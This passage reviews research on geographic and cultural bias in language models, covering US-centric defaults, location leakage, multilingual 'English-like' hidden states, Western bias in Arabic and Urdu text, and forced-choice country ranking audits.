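If the reconstructed counts are right, the lower rows are more likely and the true rate may be well under 9%, but 31 answers are too few to say how far under. In one example from Lee and colleagues, which has a less accurate judge, a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled answers.

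The human labels are uncertain too. The two people who labelled the answers for US bias reached a kappa of only 0.28, which rose to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. On each of the other criteria with a reported kappa, they ended near 0.8 or higher. US bias can be hard to label because, for example, one answer to "Tell me the easiest way to make the most money" suggests Craigslist and DoorDash, which are American companies, but cites no American law or agency.

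### Web search

When the researchers ran every question again with web search switched on, the average failure rate rose from 9.1% to 13.1%, although search might be expected to help a model find the right country's rules. The rates for each model below combine the published figures for factual and analytical questions, weighted by the number of questions of each type.

| Model | Without search | With search |
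|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.9% | 20.8% |

Only Gemini improved with search, and its improvement was statistically significant. The other two models failed more often, by 6 and 11 percentage points. The paper lists these changes as not significant, but its test could detect only a decrease in failures. Increases of this size over some 3,000 matched questions are much too large to be chance.

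Some of the rise in Claude's US-bias score may come from how the judge scores answers. With search on, the share of Claude's answers that the judge marked as sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) went from about 9% to 44%. Search seems unlikely to make a model nearly five times as sycophantic. It more likely changed the form of Claude's answers in a way the judge penalises, which could also affect the US-bias score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a shared correction becomes unreliable when a judge is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In its biology case study, several standard corrections ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The same could happen when comparing one model's answers with and without search, so the judge's accuracy would have to be measured separately for each condition.

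Search could also increase US framing directly. An English query that names no country is likely to return many American pages, which give a model a US agency and a dollar figure to quote when it would otherwise have answered in general terms. *WildSEEK* didn't test this explanation, but its data do suggest that using more websites doesn't solve the problem, as would be expected if the additional sites are also American. For the analytical questions, Claude drew on 10,033 web domains and GPT-5.4 on 1,338, yet Claude failed twice as often.

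### Telling the model where the user is

Both the search and the answer could be more local if the system knew the user's country. Many companies already insert the country into the prompt, where the user doesn't see it. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested how this affects requests unrelated to location. They ran 100 open-ended prompts, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", for each of 193 countries. With the location set to Kiribati, one model wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati.

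They inserted the country as a short user profile above the request, as a line in the system prompt, or both. An output counted as location leakage if it contained the country's name or any word of more than three letters from that name. When no location was given, at most 0.04% of outputs counted as leakage.

| Model | System prompt | User profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
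| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

Col and Chan describe the highest rate as 793 times the baseline, but the baseline was only 8 outputs in 19,300. The percentages are more informative, though they may understate the effect, since a story set in Sydney doesn't count unless the word "Australia" also appears. But the system prompt told the model to "avoid being generic", which encourages local detail. That instruction can't fully explain the leakage, because the user profile didn't include it and produced more leakage in four of the five models.

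Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Between 0.5% and 2.9% of Llama's outputs then contained "unknown", up to 72 times the baseline for country names, and they conclude that the mere presence of a profile changes the output. Some outputs support this, including one that is set "in the kingdom of Unknown". But "unknown" is an ordinary English word, so a fair baseline would be how often it appears when there is no profile.

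Leakage biases answers towards the user's location. Unlike a US default, it has no single direction when averaged over all users, but it slants each user's answers consistently. Claude's leakage rate also varied by region, at 1.4 to 1.6 times its average for countries in Oceania and about 0.8 times for Asian countries. A country's wealth made no measurable difference to the rate.

Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on examples that paired every country with the same neutral answer barely changed their leakage rates (from 13.7% to 13.6% for Llama, and from 12.8% to 12.9% for Qwen). Col and Chan infer that the tendency is embedded in pre-training, but the evidence is weak because they tested only one lightweight method on two small models. Training a model to ignore location entirely would also make it worse at questions where location matters, such as those about tax.

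Whether leakage is a fault depends on the request, as Col and Chan acknowledge. An Australian may be pleased to find Sydney in a film plot. Their experiment included no questions that need a location, so it measures a side effect of the remedy and not how well the remedy works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. It had an undeclared US default in 9.9% of its answers to real questions, and a line in the system prompt caused unneeded local references in 3.8% of its outputs. The studies used different prompts, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but a stray mention of Kiribati harms the user far less than a missed deadline for a legal claim. Location data can still point to the wrong law, for instance when someone in Germany asks about a parent's estate in England. Asking the user helps in that case.

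### What conversation logs could show

The harm a US default does depends on where the people asking live, which neither a single user nor an outside auditor can know. The company that runs the chatbot, however, can often infer a user's rough location from their internet connection or billing address. It could count how often users reply "I'm in Canada" after an answer about the IRS. It could also rerun logged questions with only the user's country changed, much as *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) varied users' names and compared ChatGPT's responses.

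The nearest published measurements concern other kinds of bias. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), a model graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and found signs of political bias in less than 0.01% of responses. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 1,000 were about politics (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. A company that reported US defaults as a share of all traffic, rather than of questions whose answers vary by country, would also get a reassuringly small number. OpenAI also left web search out of its evaluation.

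Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Anthropic used Claude to label the values expressed in its own answers. After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values, Anthropic found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of it.

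Such differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, so finding them requires logs. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If both models' scores follow bell curves of about the same width, a randomly chosen Opus conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet one only about 61% of the time. The study didn't look at which country's rules Claude assumes.

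Outside researchers are beginning to get limited access to data on real conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations, though none studied national defaults. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Because nobody could read the conversations, a badly worded question could produce misleading categories without anyone noticing. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection that leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations. WildChat is also one of the four sources of *WildSEEK*, whose mix of questions may therefore differ from what people ask today.

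The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study "systemic risks" once the obligations apply in January 2027. A researcher could ask how often people in Europe who name no country receive American rules, but would have to show that this is a systemic risk. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is not settled how far it covers answers that the model writes without searching.

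## Questions in other languages: where English assumptions persist

All the real questions in *WildSEEK* were in English. On legal questions, the language of the prompt changes which country's rules a model applies, so someone who asks in Arabic or Urdu may avoid the American default. But an answer in another language can still contain assumptions from English. A story in fluent Urdu, for example, may mix up maternal and paternal grandmothers, who have different names in Urdu but share one word in English. One proposed explanation is that models do much of their processing in something close to English and switch to the user's language only at the end.

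### The logit lens

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 80 of them in the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token so far. The model turns only the last layer's state into words, by comparing it with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Writing h for the hidden state and u_t for the stored list of token t, the probability of t as the next token is

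P(t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ exp(u_s · h)

where the sum runs over all tokens s in the vocabulary. The score u_t · h is higher the more closely the two lists match. The logit lens applies this formula to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. The model had to translate a single word (such as the French "fleur") into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read off the probabilities of both the Chinese word and its translation.

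When the 80-layer version translated into Chinese, neither language stood out in the first 40 layers. The English word ("flower") was more likely from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated only in the last ten layers. The gap-filling task produced much the same pattern, but in the repetition task the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back. Most of the hidden state has little effect on the next word, so the lens can't show what that part contains.

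### Later models

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended the test to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether the English equivalent had appeared in earlier layers. It often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in two of the four models it seldom appeared for grammatical words such as the French "du". The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret, because some Dutch and French words are spelled the same as their English equivalents, such as the Dutch "water".

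| Model | Languages its developers trained it for | Mandarin words that appeared in English first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

The more languages a model covers, the less English appears. Aya is also the only one of the four that its developers trained for Mandarin, which may alone explain its low figure.

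Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote. They took the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting words, such as "love" and "hate", and added it to the state while the model was writing, to push the text towards love. Differences calculated from English text generally worked better than those calculated from text in the output language. This is stronger evidence than the lens alone, because it shows that English-like states influence the answer. But English might work better simply because the models have learned its words more precisely.

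Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reached a more mixed conclusion about one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* breaks the model's computation down into features, units that often respond to one recognisable idea. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. English still had an advantage, since the features for "large" often had stronger direct links to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones. They describe English as the default output of a multilingual system. They obtained satisfying results for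 only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes.

The language in the middle layers also depends on the training text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined LLM-jp, a model trained on equal amounts of Japanese and English. Its middle layers showed almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese. They showed more Japanese than English when it wrote Chinese, and more English than Japanese when it wrote French.

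Recent Chinese-built models don't seem to need English for their written reasoning either. According to *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), Qwen3-32B solved mathematics problems at least as well when it reasoned in Chinese as in English. A newer LLM-jp model got 49% right when it reasoned in Japanese and 44% in English. These results cover only the steps a model writes down, so its hidden states could still look English.

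### English words or shared concepts

Researchers disagree about what the English-like states mean. Schut and colleagues hold that models make their main choices of meaning in a space centred on English. If so, answers in other languages could carry English-speaking assumptions. The other interpretation is that the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language, and these look English only because the lens can only show them in a vocabulary dominated by English.

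The lens formula shows how this could happen. If "flower" scores just 2 higher than its Chinese equivalent, it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely, a split of 88 to 12. A small difference in the hidden state can therefore make a model look as if it is working in English. Many foreign words also have no token of their own. Only 13% of the Russian words that Wendler and colleagues used had one, compared with 43% of the German and 55% of the French. They noticed that the detour through English seemed weaker where a language had its own tokens.

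The best evidence for shared concepts comes from altering a model's hidden states as it translates. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 translate "lemon" from French into Chinese, and inserted a hidden state from a separate run translating "book" from German into Italian. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still wrote the Chinese for "lemon". When they inserted it between roughly layers 12 and 16 of 32, the model wrote the Italian for "lemon", and in later layers, the Italian for "book". The model had evidently determined the output language before the concept.

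This result doesn't rule out concepts that are tied to a language, so Dumas and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for one concept over prompts in several languages. The model translated better from this average than from a single language, whereas the average should have been a useless mixture if each state were tied to its language. They found similar results in six other models, including Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of shared space in models they trained without any English, so English isn't needed to create one.

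How much English a researcher finds also depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three methods on the same hidden states, in up to 12 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens showed the most English. The tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's state to resemble the last layer's, showed much less, as did a probe that doesn't use the vocabulary and instead identifies the language whose typical hidden states are nearest.

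The adjustment makes sense because layers can encode the same thing differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain lens fails to give plausible words for some models. But researchers train the tuned lens to predict the model's final output, so if that output is Chinese, the adjustment could hide a real English stage. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for that reason. Bayazit and colleagues say their comparison can't settle which lens is right.

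They also expected instruction tuning to make the middle layers more English, because tuning data is often more heavily English than the original corpus, but it made little difference.

Most of these experiments can't show whether English assumptions affect the answer, because they use words such as "book", "lemon" and "small", which have close equivalents in every language tested. A model would produce the same Chinese word for "lemon" whether it started from the English word or from a language-neutral concept. The answers would differ only where English lacks a distinction that the other language makes, or where English speakers assume something different from speakers of that language.

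Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2 one such question in Japanese, about the month in which the Japanese school year begins. The model's middle layers favoured September, the usual month in the United States, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in the later layers. LLM-jp showed no sign of September. This is the most direct evidence that an English-like state can contain an American assumption. But Llama 2 still answered correctly, and the example comes from a small set of questions put to a model from 2023.

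### Western names in Arabic sentences

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models for Western bias in Arabic text. The researchers collected Arabic tweets, removed a name, dish, city or similar item from each, and compared the probabilities the models gave to Arab and Western replacements. In 250 of the sentences, only an Arab item made sense, as when the writer was praising her own Arab cooking. The Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of pairs of one Arab and one Western item in which a model gives the Western item the higher probability. It should be close to 0 for these sentences, but most models scored between 40% and 60%. When models continued Arabic sentences freely, some mentioned alcoholic drinks even after a reference to Islamic prayer.

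These scores suggest that the models largely ignored the context, since they scored about the same on 378 other sentences with no cultural cue, where a Western item isn't an error. The scores don't show that models prefer Western items overall, because choosing at random would score 50%.

Models can make these mistakes without an English stage, since models trained only on Arabic also scored high. Naous and colleagues also tested programs that only count four-word sequences and have no hidden states. Of the six Arabic collections used to train these programs, Wikipedia produced the most Western scores, largely because many of its articles are about Western subjects. Local news and tweets produced the least Western scores. Translated text may also contribute. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites the argument that many Arabic models neglect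 the culture of particular countries because their developers use machine-translated training data. Most multilingual models scored higher than the Arabic-only ones, so English may add to the problem.

A follow-up, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), makes it seem even less likely that the bias comes from working in English. It gave newer models the same sentences in Arabic and in English, and the models adapted to Arab contexts better in English for nearly every kind of item. If working in English caused the bias, English prompts should have been no better than Arabic ones. Naous and Xu also asked Llama 3.3 to pick out the place name in a text. In Arabic, it was right for 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones. In English, it was right for about 99% of Arab places and nearly 100% of Western ones.

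Many Arabic names are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, for example, is a dish, but the word also means "flipped", while "lasagna" refers only to a dish. Some of the models' apparent preference for the West is therefore difficulty in recognising Arabic names.

Not all newer tests show a bias towards the West. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, put 20 requests for advice, with no cultural cues, to five models in six languages. They translated the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. It matched most answers to the culture of the question's language, such as Indian culture for Hindi. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that English assumptions shape every answer. However, the judging model had to pick one of six cultures, with no "none" option, so the mention of a single city or currency may have decided some cases.

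Models can also lack the relevant knowledge in every language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini chose the right option in 87% of multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture, but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of its open answers. Some of the wrong explanations substituted Western customs, though this doesn't seem to have been the most common error. Most models did no better when asked in English, so poor translation can't be the main cause.

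These studies use different tasks, so they can't show how much the effect has shrunk since 2023, but it has not disappeared. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 Urdu stories and told them to use a Pakistani setting. In one GPT-5.1 story, a rickshaw driver mentions a "gas station", which Pakistanis call a petrol pump. Another has yellow wallpaper in a village bedroom, where limewash would be more likely. The wallpaper is weaker evidence because some of the story titles came from classic English fiction, which may have included "The Yellow Wallpaper". Such substitutions were only a small share of the errors, but giving the models examples to follow left most of the cultural errors in place.

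English can also influence the style. The stories contained 623 dashes of a kind that Urdu prose doesn't normally use. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites similar evidence that models overuse English-like vocabulary and sentence structure in other languages.

### Two grandmothers

The most common contextual error Adeeba and colleagues found was the wrong word for a relative. In Urdu, a father's mother is *dadi* and a mother's mother is *nani*. A DeepSeek story describes a visit to the mother's side of the family but calls the grandmother there *dadi*.

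Chinese makes the same distinction, with *nainai* for a father's mother and *waipo* for a mother's. If someone translates an Urdu sentence about a *nani* into Chinese by way of English, the English version has only "grandmother", which doesn't show which side of the family she belongs to. A model translating that into Chinese has to guess, and will probably choose the more common Chinese word. Suppose it gives *nainai* a probability of 60% and *waipo* 40% (invented figures). Sampling at a temperature of 0.3, it would choose *nainai* 79% of the time, turning 79% of maternal grandmothers into paternal ones but only 21% of paternal grandmothers into maternal ones. Even if the distinction were lost in only 5% of sentences, the error rates would be about 4% and 1%, so the errors would still favour the father's family.

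A language model can keep the "mother's side" part of *nani* even if the logit lens shows "grandmother" in its middle layers. The hidden state has thousands of numbers, so it can encode that detail somewhere the lens doesn't show. Later layers can also get it from the word *nani* in the prompt.

Adeeba and colleagues think the errors they found fit an English-like stage, after which the model picks the most frequent Urdu word. But they did not examine hidden states, and a model might confuse *dadi* and *nani* simply because the two words occur in similar sentences. One of their examples is also doubtful, because they object to a brother calling his sister's son *bhanja*, which is the right word by their own definition.

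The method of Dumas and colleagues could test the idea. The middle-layer state from a prompt that translates *nani* into Chinese would be inserted into a prompt that translates *dadi*. If the output changed to *waipo*, the state had kept the side of the family. If the output stayed *nainai*, the state had probably lost it. A second test would train two models that differ only in how much English they see. If English causes the confusion, removing it should reduce confusion between *dadi* and *nani* far more than confusion between "brother" and "sister", which English keeps apart. The answers should be tested as well as the hidden states, because *Double Trouble* (2026) found that training on a second language changes a model's internal English concepts but cautions that this need not change what the model writes.

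The same kind of loss can occur with legal terms. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) warns that models may impose Anglo-American concepts on languages that divide a specialised field differently. A German answer could use the correct word for a disinherited daughter's share, *Pflichtteil*, but wrongly add the English condition that she must need the money.

A reader who knows only Urdu would notice that *dadi* (father's mother) was wrong if the story also said that the family was visiting the mother's parents. Without such a clue, nothing in the sentence is wrong, and she can't tell whether the model chose the father's mother for this story or used her by default. To find a bias, she would have to count the grandmothers of each kind in many stories and know how often each should appear. An English-speaking auditor who has the stories translated can't even tell the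 two apart, because both words are translated as "grandmother". Jain and Chopra's check relied on English translations, so it would miss the error too. "Gas station" is easier to catch because it looks foreign in an Urdu sentence, whereas *dadi* is an ordinary Urdu word.

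## Twenty million comparisons of places

Comparisons between places are much quicker to count than the grandmothers in a batch of stories, because someone has to read every story. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" between March and May 2025. The model had to answer each one with a single name.

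### From one-word answers to a map

Kerche and colleagues had the model compare 197 countries, the states of the US and Brazil, 170 American and British cities, and 162 neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. Their 311 questions ranged from which place is more politically stable to which has smellier people. Throughout, they instructed the model to give only the name and added, "You have to pick one."

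In early tests, some questions led the model to choose whichever country came first, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. For 197 countries, that takes 197 × 196, or 38,612, queries per question. A country gained a point for each opponent it beat in both orders, lost a point for each opponent that beat it in both, and scored zero for a split decision. Each country therefore had a score between −196 and 196, and the researchers coloured a world map by rank.

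No single answer behind such a map looks strange, but together the answers place most African countries in the lowest group for "smarter".

The scores show how regularly the model prefers a country, but not how strongly. If it picks a country with probability p against some opponent, and the order makes no difference, the expected score from that opponent is

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

Suppose the model prefers one country to each of the others by 55% to 45%. At a temperature of 1, that country would score about 20 out of 196. Kerche and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which turns 55/45 into 88/12 and raises the score to about 150. A deep colour on the map can therefore come from a slight preference.

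The model gave the same answer to a repeated query 97% of the time, so chance alone should produce ties in only about 3% of the pairs. About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, so most of these came from refusals or from the order of the names. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, about ugliness, stupidity or laziness, and least common for questions about society, such as safety and corruption. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid judging people but not countries.

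### Rich places on top, with exceptions

Kerche and Graham (2026) report in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* that the model tended to choose the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as "better", "smarter" or "happier", while much of Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia and Latin America came near the bottom. For "smarter", every high-income country was in the top group and Chad came last. Within Brazil, São Paulo ranked high on the same question and the northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão ranked low. The model also judged people more beautiful in whiter or better-off neighbourhoods.

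Fame alone can't explain the neighbourhood results. A model that simply named the better-known place would also choose rich districts as the ugliest, but the answers still reflected better on rich districts when the researchers asked which neighbourhoods were uglier, smellier or more ignorant.

Not every ranking follows wealth. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria ranked well for music. Rich American cities also get mixed rankings. According to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries*, Chicago came fifth of 91 for food but in the bottom ten for friendliness.

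Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings with five types of bias, which they say overlap.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Places with little easily collected text, especially in English, do badly | France is first for bread, while sub-Saharan Africa ranks low despite local breads such as kisra |
| Pattern | The model repeats word pairings that are common in its training text | Rich countries are "smarter", perhaps because phrases like "smart Finns" are common |
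| Averaging | Many different sources shrink to one familiar theme | Iran is first for poetry, probably because of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | Stereotypes survive if they are too mild for safety training to remove | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", has the best vibes and North Korea the worst |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something hard to measure | The US and Israel, which have plenty of venture capital, rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit" |

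These explanations are plausible, but the audit doesn't test them. Kerche and colleagues attribute Western Sahara's last place for musicians to a lack of text about it. They also suggest that a lack of text can help a country, because a few stars like Fela Kuti then dominate the model's training text about Nigerian music. If a lack of text can either raise or lower a country's rank, it doesn't predict any particular ranking. A better test would use a model whose training text is public, count what that text contains about each country's musicians, and predict the ranking before asking the model.

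### Does the forced choice create the pattern?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that, because such research relied on older models and forced choices, it "doesn't reflect how ChatGPT is typically used or how current models behave today". The article includes no reply from Kerche and colleagues, but they had already acknowledged in their paper that forced choice suppresses nuance and may hide the effect of measures against bias that ordinary users benefit from. They defend the method as a way to expose associations that the model's usual caution conceals. They also argue that direct queries through OpenAI's programming interface, which other software uses to reach the model, are part of how people use ChatGPT.

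OpenAI is right about ordinary conversation, at least for the rudest questions. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT won't name the laziest American state if a user asks, although the forced comparisons ranked Mississippi laziest. When Kerche and colleagues asked the ordinary ChatGPT website for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria and named no single winner. But the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western, so the answer was still skewed, although this was only one conversation.

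AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) ran into the same problem while designing the experiment in *Need or Reputation?*. They had five models play a professor who receives an email asking for a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV. In a pilot that presented one request at a time, every model approved every request, regardless of the sender's country. Preferences appeared only when the models had to choose between two people.

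So a forced choice can reveal a preference that has no effect on most users. A user who asks for a recipe from Chad, for example, is unlikely to be affected by how the model ranks Chad for bread. The preference matters when the task is itself a choice, such as when an employer asks for the best three of forty applicants or a company wants one city for a new office.

A skew can also appear in free text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash describe 3,000 street scenes from around the world. The models described each scene once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. On a scale where 0 means no difference in meaning, the neutral descriptions differed by 0.134 from those written from a European and North American viewpoint, and by an average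 of 0.174 from those written from the other six.

These models are more recent than GPT-4o-mini, and they did not have to pick a winner. The result shows which viewpoint the neutral description resembles, but it does not show that the description is wrong. The pattern is also not a simple division between the West and the rest, because Oceania's viewpoint, which includes Australia and New Zealand, was among the furthest from the neutral description.

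### Repeating the test on other models

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues repeated a small part of the country audit on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, France's Mistral Small 4 and a Chinese Qwen3 model. They used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two were factual, about democracy and life expectancy. The models could reason before choosing, and they were tested in five settings: with no stated task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

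On matters of taste, the Claude, Mistral and Qwen models all leaned towards the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. So not all language models lean towards rich countries. The direction of the lean also doesn't depend in any simple way on the developer's home country, since these three models come from the United States, France and China.

The setting also affected the rankings. For matters of taste, the gap between the average ranks of the Global North (the richer countries) and the Global South shifted by 1.9 places out of 15 between settings, compared with 0.4 for factual questions. All five models were more favourable to the North when they had no stated task and more favourable to the South when writing a video script. Kerche and colleagues gave no task, so their audit may have tested GPT-4o-mini under conditions where it was close to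 its most favourable to the North.

Trhlik and colleagues do not overturn the original finding, because they tested no OpenAI model and did not ask about "smarter" or "better bread". Their eight countries from the Global South were Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and Saudi Arabia, all of which feature heavily in English writing about culture, travel or politics. They also left out Chad, Western Sahara and the Marshall Islands, which were at or near the bottom of rankings in the original audit. A model could prefer Brazil to Switzerland for its vibes and still put little-known countries last. All the prompts were in English again, so the objection about language still applies.

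### When following income is not an error

A ranking that favours rich countries can be accurate. Brazil's homicide rate is many times Germany's, so "Germany" is the right answer to the question about safety if safety means a low risk of murder. People in rich countries also tend to live longer. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) chose geography for studying bias because many answers about places can be checked against ground truth. Kerche and colleagues left the comparison of their rankings with outside statistics to later papers, and they warn against reading the rankings as simply correct or incorrect. Their maps therefore show skew, but whether a map also shows directional error depends on the question.

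Answers about safety could be checked for bias against a measure chosen in advance, such as the homicide rate, using only pairs of countries with reliable figures. Suppose, for illustration, that the richer country is safer in 800 of 1,000 such pairs. A model that always names the richer country will be right 80% of the time, even if it knows nothing about crime, but all 200 of its errors will be against the poorer country. Bias would therefore appear as a higher error rate when the poorer country is safer than when the richer one is.

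This requires a model that can handle the statistics. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) tested models' local knowledge in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, using over 12,000 questions based on census data, local news and social media. They found severe weaknesses in numerical reasoning on the structured questions, so some wrong answers about safety may be noise rather than bias.

"Smarter" and "better bread" have no such reference. International school tests measure what pupils have learned, not how clever a nation's people are, and many poor countries don't take part. Nobody has compared bread from 197 countries in a blind tasting.

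Adjusting for national income instead could hide the bias. If a model calls people smart because their country is rich, African and European countries with the same income will get the same score. The difference between continents will disappear from the adjusted figures, even though the model still treats wealth as intelligence. The adjustment shows what a preference depends on, but not whether the preference is justified.

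A better test for bread would use questions that differ only in the country's name. A researcher could describe two loaves with the same ingredients, baking time and crust, say that one is from France and the other from Chad, and then swap the labels. If the model preferred the loaf labelled French both times, it would be marking down identical bread for being from Chad.

The experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues shows what adjusting for income can reveal. Their models chose between one requester from the Global North and one from the Global South, in both orders, with the two requests otherwise identical. GPT-4o chose the southern requester 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87%. They then estimated P, the probability of choosing the southern requester, from the gap in income per person:

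ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log₁₀(income of southern country / income of northern country) + effect of order

When the two incomes are equal, the logarithm is zero and *a* gives the remaining preference. At equal income, *P* was 35% for GPT-4o, 48% for Claude and 60% for Gemini. These models mostly favoured poor countries, such as Ethiopia and Rwanda, rather than the South as such. Two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, chose the southern requester only 11% to 13% of the time at equal income, and income had little effect on their choices. The equal-income figures are less certain than they look, because the southern country was the richer one in only 6.3% of the comparisons.

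Kerche and colleagues audited a smaller version of GPT-4o, and on the one question where they compared the two models, the choices differed only about 3% of the time. Yet GPT-4o favoured poor countries when asked who should get a free article. Both results could come from the same association between a country's name and poverty, which would count against a country when the question is about intelligence and in its favour when the question is about need. If so, it would be misleading to say that the model generally prefers rich places.

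### Cities without their names

Removing the names is another way to find out what a model responds to. *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* gave ten small open models anonymous descriptions of real cities, mostly from a sample of 2,000, covering 40 characteristics such as population, roads and tree height. The models rated how typical each was of what people mean by "a city". When the researchers put the names back, Philadelphia and San Antonio had the highest ratings, and Tataouine in Tunisia was among the lowest.

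The researchers then adjusted the ratings for the cities' size and level of development. The table shows how many percentage points each region's cities ranked above the global midpoint on the characteristics that don't measure size.

| Adjusted for | Europe | Northern America |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +14.1 | +10.3 |
| Population, built-up area and density | +10.2 | +1.5 |
| The same, plus human development | +4.2 | −2.3 |

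City size and density accounted for almost all of Northern America's advantage, and Europe's fell by about 70% after both adjustments. The models were never given place names, so these advantages came from characteristics that are more common in some regions than in others. Europe's remaining 4.2 points presumably reflect characteristics that the adjustments left out. Instructions in Chinese produced much the same picture of a typical city.

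Whether the models are wrong depends on what "typical" means. The median city in the data has about 110,000 residents, while the models' typical city has about 500,000. That is too big if every city counts equally, but less so if cities are weighted by population. More worryingly, the models ranked cities almost identically for typicality and desirability in the quarter or so of cases where the researchers could measure both reliably. A planner who asks such a model for a typical city may therefore get one the model rates as desirable.

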